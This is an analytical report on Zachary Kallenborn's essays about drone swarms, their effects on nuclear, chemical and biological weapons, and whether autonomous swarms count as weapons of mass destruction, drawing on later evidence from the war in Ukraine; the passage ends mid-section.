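# Zachary Kallenborn's War on the Rocks essays on drone swarms and weapons of mass destruction

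## The essays and what they mean by a drone swarm

Zachary Kallenborn is an American national security analyst who writes about drone swarms, weapons of mass destruction and terrorism. He works as a consultant and holds fellowships at several research centres. One of them, the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, states in its profile, *Zachary Kallenborn*, that he has written more than 50 articles and holds the US Army's official title of "mad scientist". The army gives this title to outsiders it consults about future war.

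Three of his essays appeared in War on the Rocks, an online magazine of defence and foreign policy whose editors aim it at policymakers and military leaders. That readership probably explains why the essays spend little time on engineering and a good deal on what the US government should do.

Kallenborn wrote the first essay, *Drones of Mass Destruction* (2019), with Philipp Bleek, a professor at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies in California and a former Pentagon adviser on nuclear, chemical and biological defence. Kallenborn had earned his master's degree at the institute in 2015. According to Mitchell Leong's notice for the institute, the essay condenses a longer article by the two men in the Nonproliferation Review. They argue that swarms could help both attackers and defenders in a nuclear contest, but would mostly help attackers who use chemical or biological weapons,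 and so might weaken the norms against those weapons.

Kallenborn alone wrote the second essay, *In Defense of 'WMD'* (2020), which was published on 23 July. He argues that the phrase "weapons of mass destruction" is worth keeping because no rival term helps governments decide when to treat a new weapon like the old ones, and that one type of drone swarm plausibly calls for that treatment. He had made the case at greater length that May in a study for the US Air Force, *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?* (2020).

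The third essay, *A Weapons of Mass Destruction Strategy for the 21st Century*, appeared on 8 September 2021. The lead author was Al Mauroni, the director of the Air Force centre that had published Kallenborn's study. Seth Carus, an emeritus professor at the National Defense University, and Ron Fizer, a retired army colonel, were the other co-authors. The four wanted a single national strategy to replace the one from 2002. Drone swarms are only one of the new dangers they list, and they say they differ on the precise answers, so the essay is a weaker guide to Kallenborn's views than the other two essays.

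All three essays depend on the term "weapons of mass destruction" (WMD), whose definition is contested. It covers at least nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and a United Nations definition from the 1940s adds radioactive-material weapons and any future weapon of comparable destructive effect. The term CBRN just lists types of weapon (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). A small quantity of ricin is therefore a CBRN weapon however few people it could kill, but whether it is also a WMD depends on the definition used.

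### What communication adds

Kallenborn and Bleek define a drone swarm as several unmanned platforms or weapons sent out for a shared objective and "autonomously altering their behavior based on communication with one another". So the drones have to exchange information, and they have to act differently because of it without waiting for a person to tell them how. The definition sets no minimum number. Nor do the drones have to fly close together: Kallenborn's Air Force study allows for a single swarm whose members are miles apart. (The 2020 essay has a shorter version, in which the platforms merely communicate to achieve common objectives. Taken literally it would let in more systems than the 2019 wording, which is the better tool for sorting cases.)

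Drones in a swarm can divide their labour. In the 2019 essay, "sensor drones" carry cameras or other instruments and report targets, hazards or defences. The rest of the group can then steer around the danger, or an "attack drone" can strike. Kallenborn and Bleek think this suits swarms to searching wide areas for things that move or hide. The Air Force study adds drones that keep the radio links stable and dummies that draw fire. It also describes what engineers call self-healing, in which the remaining drones adjust when the swarm loses a member. Kallenborn expects swarm size to be limited mainly by the capacity to manage the information passing among the drones, and computing to keep raising that limit.

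The same links are a weakness, because the drones stop working as a swarm if an enemy jams the signals between them. Kallenborn and Bleek also warn that an enemy might hack the swarm, feed it false information or plant misleading signals in its surroundings, and they expect swarms to become more vulnerable to cyberattack as they become more sophisticated.

Kallenborn uses the term "drones en masse" for many drones flying together without links to one another. One or more people coordinate them, either live or through a program written in advance. An enemy can't disrupt them by jamming signals between drones, but can still cut the link to an operator. They are also much easier to build from off-the-shelf parts, which matters most for terrorist groups and other non-state actors. Their size is limited by how many aircraft a few operators can follow at once.

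Some of the confusion comes from an older military meaning of "swarming." The RAND researchers John Arquilla and David Ronfeldt used the word for a tactic of striking one point from all directions, in pulses, from near and far. People used this tactic long before drones existed, including Mongol horse archers in the 12th and 13th centuries. Kallenborn notes that a drone swarm is well suited to the tactic but does not have to use it.

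A swarm can also have a person decide whether to fire. Kallenborn uses "fully autonomous" only for systems that both move on their own and choose their own targets, and his claim about weapons of mass destruction applies only to armed swarms of that kind.

### Hard cases

At the 2018 Winter Olympics, about a thousand drones drew the Olympic rings, a dove and a snowboarder in the sky. In the Air Force study, Kallenborn uses the show as an example of the complex behaviour that interconnection makes possible. He acknowledges in an endnote that the drones followed a preset program, did not communicate with one another and were therefore not a true swarm. The mistake is easy to make because a spectator on the ground cannot see the difference. He also cites a Pentagon test, which is a better example because its 103 unarmed microdrones, by his account, made decisions collectively.

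The attack on Russian bases in Syria in January 2018 is harder to classify. Thirteen armed drones flew at the Khmeimim airbase and a nearby naval facility. According to Safi's 2019 Guardian article, *Are drone swarms the future of aerial warfare?*, Russia's defence ministry said that its forces shot down seven and jammed six. Neither figure shows whether the drones were a swarm. Jamming can defeat any drone that needs a radio link to its operator or a satellite signal to navigate. Calling the 13 a swarm would require evidence that they exchanged data in flight and changed their behaviour in response. Without that evidence, they count as drones en masse. Maaike Verbruggen, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 2021, pointed out that one application can send commands to many drones at once without the drones coordinating with each other. She conceded that the line between a swarm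 and a lot of drones is not always clear.

The largest cases come from the war in Ukraine. Artem Veselov's *Drone Swarms* (2026), a commentary for the Ukrainian military news site Militarnyi, examines Russia's raids with hundreds of Shahed attack drones, which the press routinely calls swarms. The drones generally fly assigned routes, and Veselov finds no public evidence that they reassign targets among themselves after losses. Some decoys may relay communications, which he says would be a step towards a swarm but not yet one. He takes the same view of Operation Spiderweb, in which Ukraine used 117 small drones on 1 June 2025 to hit bomber bases deep inside Russia. Its coordination came from eighteen months of human planning. Despite the damage they did, both cases are drones en masse on Kallenborn's definition.

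Some Ukrainian drone groups do meet the 2019 definition, because communication between the drones changes their behaviour. In September 2025 The Wall Street Journal (2025) reported that AI-powered swarms had entered the battlefield. *Drone Swarms Go to War*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes squads running on software from a US-based startup, Swarmer, in which the drones decide among themselves which will attack first and when. According to Veselov, an operator defines the mission and the target area, and the drones can then divide up scouting and striking, adjust their routes and react to losses. These groups are much smaller than a Shahed raid, and Veselov gives their size as three, eight or at most twenty-five drones.

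A newer system is closer to the boundary between a swarm and drones en masse. In November 2026, the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine described group flights that carry cargo to the front in *Multi-drone control* (2026). An operator marks an area on a map, software plans routes that keep the drones from colliding, and they fly there without GPS. The operator can switch between drones with a click and takes manual control for the last minutes. One battalion doubled its deliveries within a month. The drones are autonomous for most of the trip, but as the ministry describes it, central software and a person coordinate them, which makes them closer to drones en masse.

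The definition therefore differs from ordinary usage, since three drones count as a swarm if they share data, while five hundred that don't are only a salvo. This helps in thinking clearly about the technology, but it is awkward for Kallenborn, because his most serious warnings are about weapons that combine large numbers with communication. In the war in Ukraine so far, the two have mostly appeared separately.

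### Whether true swarms exist yet

Kallenborn believes that armies have already used swarms. In his handbook chapter *Swarming Drones*, he names Israel as the first state to use one in combat, in May 2021. In *A Plague on the Horizon* (2024), he wrote that some states had begun to link their armed drones into collaborative swarms, though he expected the technology to spread unevenly. That same year he wrote for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the West Point military academy, that simple swarms were increasingly sold commercially, though not yet at any significant scale.

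In August 2025, War on the Rocks published *Drones Aren't Swarming Yet*, in which Bates and Quick (2025) wrote, "We have seen no evidence of true drone swarming, anywhere." They don't count light shows, teams that follow a leader drone, or a hundred drones under one operator as swarms. They define a swarm as a distributed system whose members maintain a shared, synchronized picture of the situation and decide together what to do next, with no central controller whose loss would stop the rest. In their hypothetical battle, two forces have 500 drones each. Each Blue drone picks a nearby enemy and avoids its neighbours, inside a formation that one person scripted. The Red drones assess the scene together and assign one drone to each target, and they keep doing so when jamming cuts them off from headquarters. Bates and Quick consider only Red a swarm, and they argue that better AI would not make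 Blue one, because clever drones would still need a reliable way to agree.

Much of this disagreement is about what "swarm" means. A follower that changes course on a signal from its leader is changing its behaviour in response to communication, so a leader-follower team can meet the 2019 definition but not the 2025 one. Bates and Quick have a fair engineering point, since a group that collapses with its leader lacks the resilience that makes swarms attractive. But their evidence is weaker than their "anywhere" suggests. They rely on interviews with at least a hundred specialists and on an absence of sightings, and the Wall Street Journal's report from Ukraine appeared within a month of their essay. Bates also runs a company that licenses distributed-systems software for national security, which is what the essay urges the Pentagon to buy. That does not make them wrong, but it is a reason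 to be careful about adopting their definition as the only true one.

By late 2026 it is hard to deny outright that drone swarms, as Kallenborn defines them, have been used in Ukraine, but a weaker denial still holds. In February 2024 the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, wrote in *Evolution Not Revolution* that the drones in Ukraine mostly had human pilots and were not broadly networked. In August 2026 Veselov credited Swarmer's system with elements of real swarm behaviour, but judged that neither Russia nor Ukraine had reached autonomous swarm warfare at scale.

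American trials also suggest that swarming technology is still immature. Katrina Manson of Bloomberg reported on Auterion, a drone software company, in an article that InternetUA (2026) carried in Ukrainian. In January 2026, Auterion's drones destroyed three inflatable tanks in Florida in a coordinated strike with live explosives, as part of a Pentagon competition called Swarm Forge. In Ukraine, however, its drones attack autonomously but one at a time. An unnamed defence official told Manson that the Pentagon had not yet found a company that could do everything it needed, and that giving the drones enough computing power to run AI was still difficult. Someone at another company in the competition told her that the radio links were hard to get right. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a November paper on how to classify such weapons, calls swarming "not yet a fully mature class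 of technology".

Official usage remains loose. *Strength in swarms* (2026), the British Army's account of a trial with American and Australian troops, describes drone swarms as "large groups of drones working together". When announcements use the term this way, readers can tell little about whether the drones share any data.

### Whether they pay

The other early dispute was over cost. The strategist T.X. Hammes had argued in War on the Rocks that the future of war belonged to "small, smart, and cheap platforms", with swarms as one example, and that costs were already low and likely to fall. Shmuel Shmuel replied that fielding the technology would cost more than most people thought. Kallenborn and Bleek took neither side, arguing that cost depends on the job and the alternatives. A swarm worth millions of dollars may be a bargain if it helps an aircraft carrier or a nuclear force survive,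 and simple, cheap drones may be enough to give a Marine infantry unit its own reconnaissance and air support.

This is sensible, but it has no figures behind it and would be hard to disprove. Kallenborn came a little closer to Shmuel's view in the Air Force study, where he expects production costs to rise as swarms gain better software, range and payload, and concedes that this could cancel some of their strategic value. Events since then support Hammes on cost. Russia builds thousands of Shahed-type drones a month, according to Veselov, and in Spiderweb relatively inexpensive drones attacked some of Russia's most expensive aircraft. But these drones were used in large numbers, not as a coordinated swarm. Developers still struggle with the radios and processors that would let hundreds of drones work as one, and nobody has yet shown what those would cost at that scale.

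## How swarms could change nuclear, chemical and biological weapons

Kallenborn and Bleek expect swarms to affect nuclear weapons differently from chemical and biological weapons. A nuclear warhead will destroy its target if it arrives, so swarms could mainly change the odds that it arrives. Chemical and biological weapons often work poorly because of the weather or the enemy's protective gear, and swarms might make them more effective.

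*Swarming Destruction*, the longer Nonproliferation Review study behind the essay, examines many uses of swarms relevant to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Kallenborn says it does not analyse whether a swarm could itself count as a WMD, a question he took up in 2020.

### Nuclear attack and defence

In the War on the Rocks essay, nuclear "offense" means getting a warhead to its target, and "defense" means preventing that or limiting the harm. A defender might use swarms to screen a target against missiles, collide with incoming bombers, or search the ocean for submarines that carry nuclear missiles. Undersea, surface and aerial drones would search together, and could follow a submarine, pass its position to a wider sensor network or attack it.

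Kallenborn and Bleek note that states are already working on drones to carry nuclear weapons, but they write more about how unarmed swarms could help an ordinary missile or bomber get past air defences. Israel had used drones as decoys that Syrian air defences mistook for aircraft, and a swarm could do this in larger numbers while moving together as real aircraft do. Because a swarm can spread out, it could also search for mobile air defences, which are hard to find and destroy. Cruise missiles could use the same technology to change their approach in flight, depending on which missiles had already hit.

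The authors think better targeting would matter most for counterforce strikes, which aim at an enemy's military forces and depend on knowing exactly where those forces are. It would matter less for strikes on cities or for retaliation. A state with more accurate weapons might also need fewer of them.

Kallenborn and Bleek say it is unclear whether swarms will improve offence more than defence. But they think defensive improvements would do more to unsettle deterrence, which works only if each side believes that the other's weapons would survive and get through. A state that thinks it can reliably stop those weapons has less reason to fear them, while one that doubts its own weapons may build more, develop new kinds and act more aggressively in a crisis. Kallenborn and Bleek think this worry is behind Russia's objections to American missile defences. They expect better delivery to affect deterrence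 less, because even a small, simple arsenal like North Korea's can already deter the United States.

This is persuasive about missile shields, but the division into offence and defence separates two similar abilities. Hunting submarines counts as defence in the essay, since a sunken submarine can't launch anything, while counterforce targeting counts as offence. Both destroy weapons before their owner can use them, and hunting submarines would be most valuable to a state that meant to strike first. The North Korean example shows that more accurate strikes on cities would add little. It doesn't show the same for strikes on arsenals, and better counterforce targeting could most easily wipe out a small arsenal.

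According to a more optimistic commentary from the Toda Peace Institute, drones strengthen deterrence because constant surveillance gives earlier warning and helps an arsenal survive. But the commentary also says that drones can find an enemy's weak points more precisely. If rivals both have that ability, neither can count on its own weapons surviving. Kallenborn and Bleek are more careful, saying that swarms could make nuclear forces more or less survivable, depending on who uses them and how.

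### A dome of 100,000 drones

The essay describes a dome of 100,000 cheap, simple drones over a valuable target. Any incoming missile, however fast or manoeuvrable, "would likely hit a drone". The essay gives no dimensions for the dome and no calculation, so the estimate that follows is this report's own.

Suppose the dome is a hemisphere with a radius of 1 kilometre, and the drones hover in a single layer, evenly spaced over its surface. Its area is 2πr², or about 6.28 million square metres, so each of the 100,000 drones would cover about 63 square metres, a square roughly 8 metres on a side.

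Suppose that a drone and an incoming warhead are each half a metre across. They touch only if their centres pass within half a metre of each other, so each drone blocks a circle of π × 0.5², or about 0.79 square metres. A warhead heading for the centre of the dome crosses the layer once, at a right angle. Its chance of hitting a drone is 0.79 divided by 63, or about 1 in 80.

Doubling the width of both the drone and the warhead would raise the chance of a hit only to 1 in 20. At the original sizes, a 50% chance would require about 4 million drones. A dome with a radius of only 100 metres would make a hit nearly certain, but the drones would have to hover less than a metre apart, and a nuclear warhead that went off 100 metres away would destroy the target anyway. A larger dome would lower the chance of a hit, which falls with the square of the radius.

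The result changes if the drones can steer into the missile's path. In the 1-kilometre dome, the nearest drone would never have to move more than 6 metres. But a small drone needs about a second to move that far from a hover, and in that time a missile at five times the speed of sound covers about 1.7 kilometres. The defenders would have to predict the missile's path to within half a metre from at least that far away, and the missile might then turn. This would take excellent tracking, very fast communication and more complex drones, so the dome would in effect be a conventional missile defence with slower interceptors.

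Kallenborn and Bleek acknowledge that it is "an open question" whether lightweight drones could damage a reentry vehicle (the shell that carries a warhead back through the atmosphere) or throw it off course. On these numbers, most missiles would pass through the swarm without even touching a drone.

The essay's related idea of using drones as "air mines" against bombers would work better. A heavy bomber with a 50-metre wingspan sweeps about 70 square metres, counting the drones' own width, so at the same spacing it would meet about one drone on average. Small drones can badly damage a wing, and a low-flying bomber leaves the defender less airspace to fill. However, bombers often don't need to come close. Kateryna Bondar explains in CSIS's *How Ukraine’s Operation “Spider’s Web” Redefines Asymmetric Warfare* that Russia's Tu-95 launches long-range cruise missiles and can carry up to 16. The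 dome would then have to stop small, fast targets again.

### Hunting submarines

If swarms could find missile submarines, they would affect deterrence more than any dome could, because states rely on those submarines to retaliate after a first strike. WCAPS's *Could unmanned underwater vehicles undermine nuclear deterrence?* reports that the US Department of Defense spent about $233 million buying underwater drones in 2016, about $87 million more than the year before, and that Russia and China were not far behind.

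Specialists have been more doubtful about the result. An article in Defence and Security describes a sensor network that might locate an enemy's entire nuclear submarine fleet and so end second-strike deterrence, but adds that "this remains unlikely". One good reason for doubt is that seawater absorbs most radio signals within a short distance, so submerged drones have to communicate mainly by sound, which travels slowly and carries little data. This is a serious handicap for a swarm, which depends on communication. Another is that a small battery-powered drone can't keep up with a nuclear-powered submarine for long.

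Swarms might do better near ports and in narrow straits, where submarines have to pass. But to escape retaliation, a state would need to find nearly all of its enemy's submarines at about the same time. *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that Russia alone has about 704 warheads on submarine missiles, and a single surviving submarine could still do enormous damage. The essay claims only that swarms "could" search for submarines, which is true, but does not discuss how complete the search would have to be.

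### The strikes on Russian bombers

Six years after the essay, drones did destroy part of a nuclear force, though on the ground rather than in the air. Ukraine said it had hit 41 Russian aircraft in Operation Spiderweb on 1 June 2025. Liang (2025), in *Russian Strategic Forces Suffer Twin Setbacks*, puts the likely losses at seven Tu-95MS strategic bombers, four Tu-22M3 intermediate-range bombers and a cargo plane. On those figures, Russia lost about one in seven of its Tu-95MS bombers. American officials estimated that around ten aircraft had been destroyed. Some higher counts include damaged aircraft, such as the figure of at least 22 that Federico Borsari gives for the Center for European Policy Analysis.

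Accounts differ on how autonomous the drones were. Bondar and Borsari write that people flew them remotely from outside Russia. Both think AI may have helped in the final approach, but Borsari acknowledges there is "no direct evidence" that it did. But Masao Dahlgren and Lachlan MacKenzie, in CSIS's *Ukraine’s Drone Swarms Are Destroying Russian Nuclear Bombers. What Happens Now?*, wrote within days of the attack that the drones found and struck targets independently. Even if Dahlgren and MacKenzie were right, these were still drones en masse, since none of these writers describes the drones exchanging information.

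The attack still helps test the essay's claim that new ways of defeating nuclear delivery systems disrupt deterrence. Russia's published doctrine allows a nuclear response to an attack on critical infrastructure if losing that infrastructure would disrupt the response of Russia's nuclear forces. Dahlgren and MacKenzie judged that the strikes met this condition but saw no public sign that Russia had changed its nuclear posture. They point out that Russia had also reacted mildly when Ukraine destroyed Tu-22M3 bombers in 2023, and more sharply when it believed the West had helped with an attack. Kristensen and colleagues note that Russia moved the surviving bombers to a base on the Kola Peninsula after one of the 2023 strikes, and Ukraine hit that base in 2025.

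The missile analyst Fabian Hoffmann offers a good explanation for Russia's restraint in Missile Matters' *Did Ukraine Undermine Russia's Strategic Deterrent?*. Bombers make up only about a tenth of Russia's strategic delivery vehicles. They are slow and easy to hit on the ground, so Russia probably never expected them to survive a full nuclear war. It relies on submarines and road-mobile missiles for retaliation. His argument fits the estimate by Kristensen and colleagues that about 200 of Russia's 1,796 deployed strategic warheads are at bomber bases. Hoffmann thinks that destroying a missile submarine in port would be a much more serious step.

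So the case is a fairly weak test of the theory, because Ukraine hit the part of the arsenal that matters least for retaliation.

Russia may still respond over the longer term by building more weapons or new ones, as the essay would predict. Soon after the attack, Starchak (2025) warned that it was uncertain how Russia's nuclear forces would develop while arms control was not functioning. The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons expired in February 2026, although Russia says it intends to keep to the limits for now. Kristensen and colleagues estimate a stockpile of about 4,400 warheads, slightly more than the year before, largely because they revised their estimate for shorter-range weapons. The increase is therefore not a sign of a build-up in response to drones, but the lack of a clear build-up isn't strong evidence against such a response, since long delays in Russia's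 bomber programmes would have prevented a quick replacement even if Russia had wanted one.

### Why chemical and biological weapons might become more attractive

The other half of the essay begins with why most states avoid chemical and biological weapons. The weapons are militarily unreliable, because wind, rain and vegetation can weaken their effect and protective gear can cancel it. They are also morally objectionable, because they tend to spread and harm people nobody meant to attack.

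Kallenborn and Bleek argue that swarms could make chemical and biological weapons more useful and less objectionable. Sensor drones would measure conditions around a target and the rest of the swarm would adjust, making the effect more predictable and limiting harm to bystanders. A swarm could also coordinate these weapons with conventional ones more closely than existing systems can, so protective gear would help the defender less. If so, more states may want the weapons, and states that already have them will have better ones. Kallenborn and Bleek also expect sophisticated terrorist groups to be interested, and mention the Islamic State.

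They illustrate the moral point with a 1968 accident, when wind carried nerve agent from the Dugway Proving Grounds, a US military test site in Utah, onto a nearby farm, where it killed thousands of sheep. Public anger helped to bring about the Nixon administration's review of the American chemical and biological programmes, which ended the biological one. The accident shows that losing control of such a weapon can turn people against it, but it doesn't show whether better control would win back their support.

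The authors leave open whether chemical and biological weapons will return. They write that the modern forms of these weapons arose in a different security environment, and that international law, public opinion and political leaders may all hold states back.

These caveats deserve more weight than the essay gives them. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the use of chemical weapons against soldiers as well as civilians and makes no exception for accurate attacks. Accuracy also doesn't seem to remove people's revulsion. Kallenborn's study for the Air Force mentions the murder of Georgi Markov, a Bulgarian dissident, with a toxin. The attack killed only its target, but the case is still notorious. People object to poison and disease as weapons, as well as to the risk for bystanders. Biological weapons pose a further problem because a contagious disease spreads from person to person after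 an attack, and no sensor on a drone can control that.

Swarms could also help defenders search for hidden weapons facilities after a war, watch borders for smuggling, and map and clean up contaminated areas without exposing people. The essay ranks these uses below the gains for attackers because attacks are rare and nobody knows whether reliable detectors can be made for drones.

A year later, co-author Bleek (2020) called "drone-pocalypse scenarios" overblown in a talk on terrorism, *Drones and CBRN Terrorism Threats and Responses*. He said that large-scale terrorism with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons was mostly hypothetical, and that drones would complicate such attacks further, leaving even fewer groups able to attempt them. Aerial drones also carry little, and Bleek thought that drones with ordinary explosives might do as much harm as many chemical attacks. An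 article in the Small Wars Journal similarly suggests that terrorists will weigh the small loads of affordable drones against other options. Bleek expected that, for the foreseeable future, drones would help the authorities responding to an attack more than they would help terrorists.

The talk and the essay don't directly contradict each other, because the essay also covers states, which can afford larger drones and more testing. But if Bleek's later assessment is right, the danger comes mainly from governments, the actors that treaties and the threat of retaliation can best restrain.

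### Tear gas dropped from drones in Ukraine

Ukraine accuses Russia of breaking the Chemical Weapons Convention on the battlefield, often with drones. In May 2024, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty, still considered the two countries' accusations against each other "insufficiently substantiated". The Kyiv Independent's *Watchdog*, which reported this, also mentioned hundreds of recorded cases of Russia using gas grenades, usually dropped from drones.

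The evidence has become stronger since then. At Kyiv's request, the OPCW sent experts to Ukraine, and laboratories tested samples from the front. A report in November 2024 covered an allegation that a drone had dropped grenades on Ukrainian troops that September. In February 2025 the OPCW (2025) confirmed tear gas in connection with three more alleged incidents. In its third report, issued in June, the OPCW (2025) found tear gas in grenades and in the soil and plants around them, with very low levels on the frame of a wrecked drone. The convention allows police to use tear gas against rioters but forbids it as a method of warfare.

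These findings establish what was in the samples, but not who used it. The OPCW records that Ukraine had collected the samples for the February report and held them in its own custody. FDD (2024), a Washington think tank that blames Russia, acknowledged that the November report did not assign responsibility. Russian diplomats told the state news agency TASS that the reports had no real basis. In March 2026, Ukraine (2026) told the OPCW's executive council that it had documented more than 12,500 incidents with hazardous chemical munitions since the full-scale invasion began. The count is Ukraine's own and isn't limited to drones.

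None of these accounts describes communication among the drones, so there is no evidence of a true swarm here either. They also don't suggest that new sensors made the gas more accurate or easier to defend morally. Tear gas is far less deadly than the weapons that worried Kallenborn and Bleek, who feared that better technology would weaken the norm against chemical weapons by making them more precise. If Ukraine's accusations are even roughly right, Russia has broken that norm thousands of times without any such improvement, in many cases with only a grenade and an ordinary drone.

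## Whether an autonomous swarm is itself a weapon of mass destruction

In the 2019 essay, swarms matter because of what they could do for or against other weapons. In his July 2020 essay, Kallenborn considers swarms that carry only conventional arms and concludes that one kind, the armed, fully autonomous drone swarm (AFADS), is "plausibly" a weapon of mass destruction. Two months earlier, in the Air Force study, he had called it a weapon of mass destruction without that qualifier.

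The study opens with *Slaughterbots*, a short film released in 2017 by the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the risks of technology. In the film, tiny drones use facial recognition to hunt down students and politicians. Its creator, the AI researcher Stuart Russell, said that autonomous weapons become weapons of mass destruction "because you can launch as many as you want". Kallenborn set out to test Russell's claim.

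### Why Kallenborn keeps the term

Seth Carus, later a co-author of the 2021 essay, found 20 definitions of WMD in use in the US government alone. Kallenborn groups them into two classes and rejects both. Some definitions list types of weapon, which doesn't help decide whether a new type belongs on the list. Others are based on the amount of harm, and would include large conventional bombs or the airliners used on 11 September 2001.

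Critics would rather drop the phrase "weapon of mass destruction." Many blame it for helping to win support for the Iraq War by making chemical and biological weapons sound as dangerous as nuclear ones. Kallenborn accepts that "CBRN" is clearer and often uses it. But he points out that it also groups very different things, from an acid attack to a bomb that destroys a city, without explaining what they have in common. Calling them all "unconventional weapons" leaves open what counts as unconventional.

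Kallenborn is right that listing certain weapons as WMD doesn't justify classifying them that way. But governments can agree to add to a list, and the treaties he most admires rely on lists. He contrasts the landmine treaty, which the United States, Russia and China never joined, with the conventions on chemical and biological weapons, which all three joined. Those conventions ban named kinds of weapon, so applying them doesn't require a definition of "mass destruction". The definition matters more legally for the Outer Space Treaty and the Seabed Treaty, which restrict WMD without defining them.

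To allow for new kinds of weapons of mass destruction, Kallenborn uses the United Nations definition, which includes future weapons "comparable in destructive effect" to the existing ones. He dates the definition to 1946, but according to the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs' *New weapons of mass destruction* (1979), the wording comes from the first resolution of the Commission for Conventional Armaments, in 1948. The United Nations' *Commission for Conventional Armaments* (1948) gives the date as 12 August. The error may come from the General Assembly's call in January 1946 to eliminate weapons "adaptable to mass destruction", which it did not define.

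The clause also supports the argument less than the essay suggests. In the Air Force study, Kallenborn had objected that chemical and biological weapons include poisons that assassins use on one person. If a weapon only has to be as destructive as those poisons, handguns qualify, and the term "weapon of mass destruction" becomes "analytically useless". He therefore needs his own tests. In the July essay, these are whether the weapon can cause mass destruction and whether it can distinguish civilians from military targets.

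### What makes a swarm one weapon

Kallenborn argues that armed swarms can pass any threshold for mass destruction, because a single swarm could have 1,000, 10,000 or perhaps 100,000 drones. If 1,000 deaths do not meet the threshold, the owner can add more drones.

The same is true of rifles and artillery shells. Conventional bombs killed tens of thousands of people in Dresden and Tokyo, but few definitions classify each bomb as a WMD. The argument works only if a swarm is a single weapon in a way that a bomber fleet is not. Communication and a shared objective can't make the difference, because bomber crews have both.

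Russell's remark suggests a better answer. A thousand rifles need a thousand people to fire them, and any of those people might refuse. If drones choose their own targets, a handful of people could launch as many as they can afford, and one decision could cause harm on a scale that once took an army. This is a real similarity to nuclear weapons, but it comes from autonomy, so a thousand autonomous drones that never communicated would share it. Kallenborn nearly concedes this when he writes that his conclusion would extend to any lethal autonomous weapon capable of mass casualties, though he expects large groups to need communication anyway, to avoid accidents and coordinate their work.

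The war in Ukraine shows why the number of decisions matters. Felix Choussat (2026), a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, attributes 80% of the war's casualties to drone strikes. Human pilots have inflicted most of this mass harm one strike at a time, and people don't usually call these drones weapons of mass destruction.

Kallenborn's evidence that swarms will be easy to enlarge is also weaker than it looks. In his summary of the study for the Modern War Institute, he cites the chip company Intel, which flew 100 drones together in 2016 and 2,018 in 2018. He writes that if all of those drones carried bombs, they could certainly inflict mass casualties. That may be true, but Intel's flights were preset light shows, like the one at the 2018 Olympics, and they show little about how easily an autonomous swarm could be enlarged.

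### A thousand hand grenades

Kallenborn sets a working threshold of 1,000 drones, each carrying as much explosive as an M67, the standard American hand grenade. He admits the figure is arbitrary and asks for modelling to improve on it.

An M67 holds 6.5 ounces of explosive, so the whole swarm would carry about 406 pounds, or 184 kilograms. The American Mark 84 aircraft bomb weighs about 2,000 pounds. Explosive makes up about 45% of the weight of bombs in this family, according to GulfLINK, a US defence website, so a Mark 84 holds about 900 pounds. That is more than twice as much explosive in one ordinary bomb as in the whole swarm. American aircraft dropped over 12,000 of these bombs in the 1991 Gulf War.

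The gap is wider for nuclear weapons, even small ones. Kallenborn puts the smallest nuclear yield at the equivalent of 20 tons of TNT, roughly a hundred times the explosive carried by the benchmark swarm. Drones with grenade-sized charges would carry a similar weight of explosive only in a swarm of about 100,000, the largest he mentions. His tentative comparison of swarms with low-yield nuclear weapons therefore can't be about explosive power.

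The claim has to rest on the swarm's ability to spread its attacks. A bomb releases all its energy in one place, whereas a thousand drones could go to a thousand places. Even then, the benchmark swarm would cause 1,000 casualties only if it killed or injured an average of one person per drone launched. Choussat reports that about 75% of some types of drone now fail to reach their targets. At that rate, 250 would arrive, and each would have to kill or injure four people on average.

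The amount of harm a swarm can do depends on how well its drones can find people, so its destructiveness comes from its software as well as its explosives, unlike a nuclear bomb's. The moral objection is that the drones can't tell who those people are. Both can be true because recognising a human being is much easier than recognising a soldier.

### Telling soldiers from civilians

The July essay calls fully autonomous swarms "inherently incapable of differentiating between civilian and military targets". A drone would have to tell a rake from a rifle through smoke or rain. It would also have to understand the situation, because a farmer may own a rifle, and a sick or wounded soldier may no longer be a lawful target.

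The Air Force study is more careful. It says that these swarms will be indiscriminate "in the near term" and that better technology may change this. It quotes the roboticist Noel Sharkey, who in 2012 expected only limited discrimination, in narrow circumstances, within the next 50 years. It also gives the contrary case from another roboticist, Ronald Arkin, who thinks that robots might eventually do better than soldiers. Arkin has six reasons:

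- A robot is expendable, so it can hold its fire for longer.
- Its sensors may be better than human senses.
- It has no fear or anger to cloud its judgement.
- It is less likely to see only what it expects to see.
- It can combine more information, faster.
- In a mixed team, it could report violations by humans.

Kallenborn replies that freedom from emotion and bias helps only if the machine's judgement is already close to a person's. He adds that reporting violations is irrelevant to robots that fight alone, and that robots are valuable, so they won't be much more cautious about firing. The point about value is weak for swarms, because he calls their drones "readily disposable" elsewhere in the same study, and their low cost is much of their appeal. He doesn't answer Arkin's points about sensors or combining information, though he grants that Arkin's case as a whole is compelling about what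 future technology might do.

In the Modern War Institute summary, Kallenborn wrote that reliable discrimination might need near-human AI, which was unlikely soon, "if ever". AI has since improved much faster than that suggests. But a capable model in a data centre doesn't give a cheap drone good judgement, and in July 2026 Choussat still thought that telling enemies from friends on the battlefield required humans. Kallenborn's near-term claim has held up so far, but "inherently" is wrong because better software could remove the limit.

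Where people use the weapon also matters. South Korea's SGR-A1 gun turret can select its own targets, but it sits in the demilitarised zone, where there are few civilians to hit. Kallenborn observes that a turret fixed on the Antarctic ice is harmless, but one with wheels might reach a research station. This is a good reason for his definition to require self-movement as well as self-targeting. He also accepts that warships are easier to identify than soldiers, and that armies could limit swarms to attacking other drones. A swarm that attacked only warships far out at sea might distinguish military from civilian targets tolerably well while still being armed, fully autonomous and very large.

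Under Kallenborn's classification, a swarm would no longer be a WMD if a person approved each target, even if every target were a civilian. This is odd because the horror of a swarm can come from how well it follows a criminal order. Kallenborn warns that a murderous government might use swarms for genocide, picking out victims by visible ethnic traits. The drones in *Slaughterbots* are selective too, and the fictional salesman boasts that they can separate good people from bad.

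### Precise gas and indiscriminate drones

Kallenborn called autonomous swarms indiscriminate a year after he and Bleek argued that swarms could make chemical attacks more discriminate. The claims are compatible only because "discriminate" can refer to two different things.

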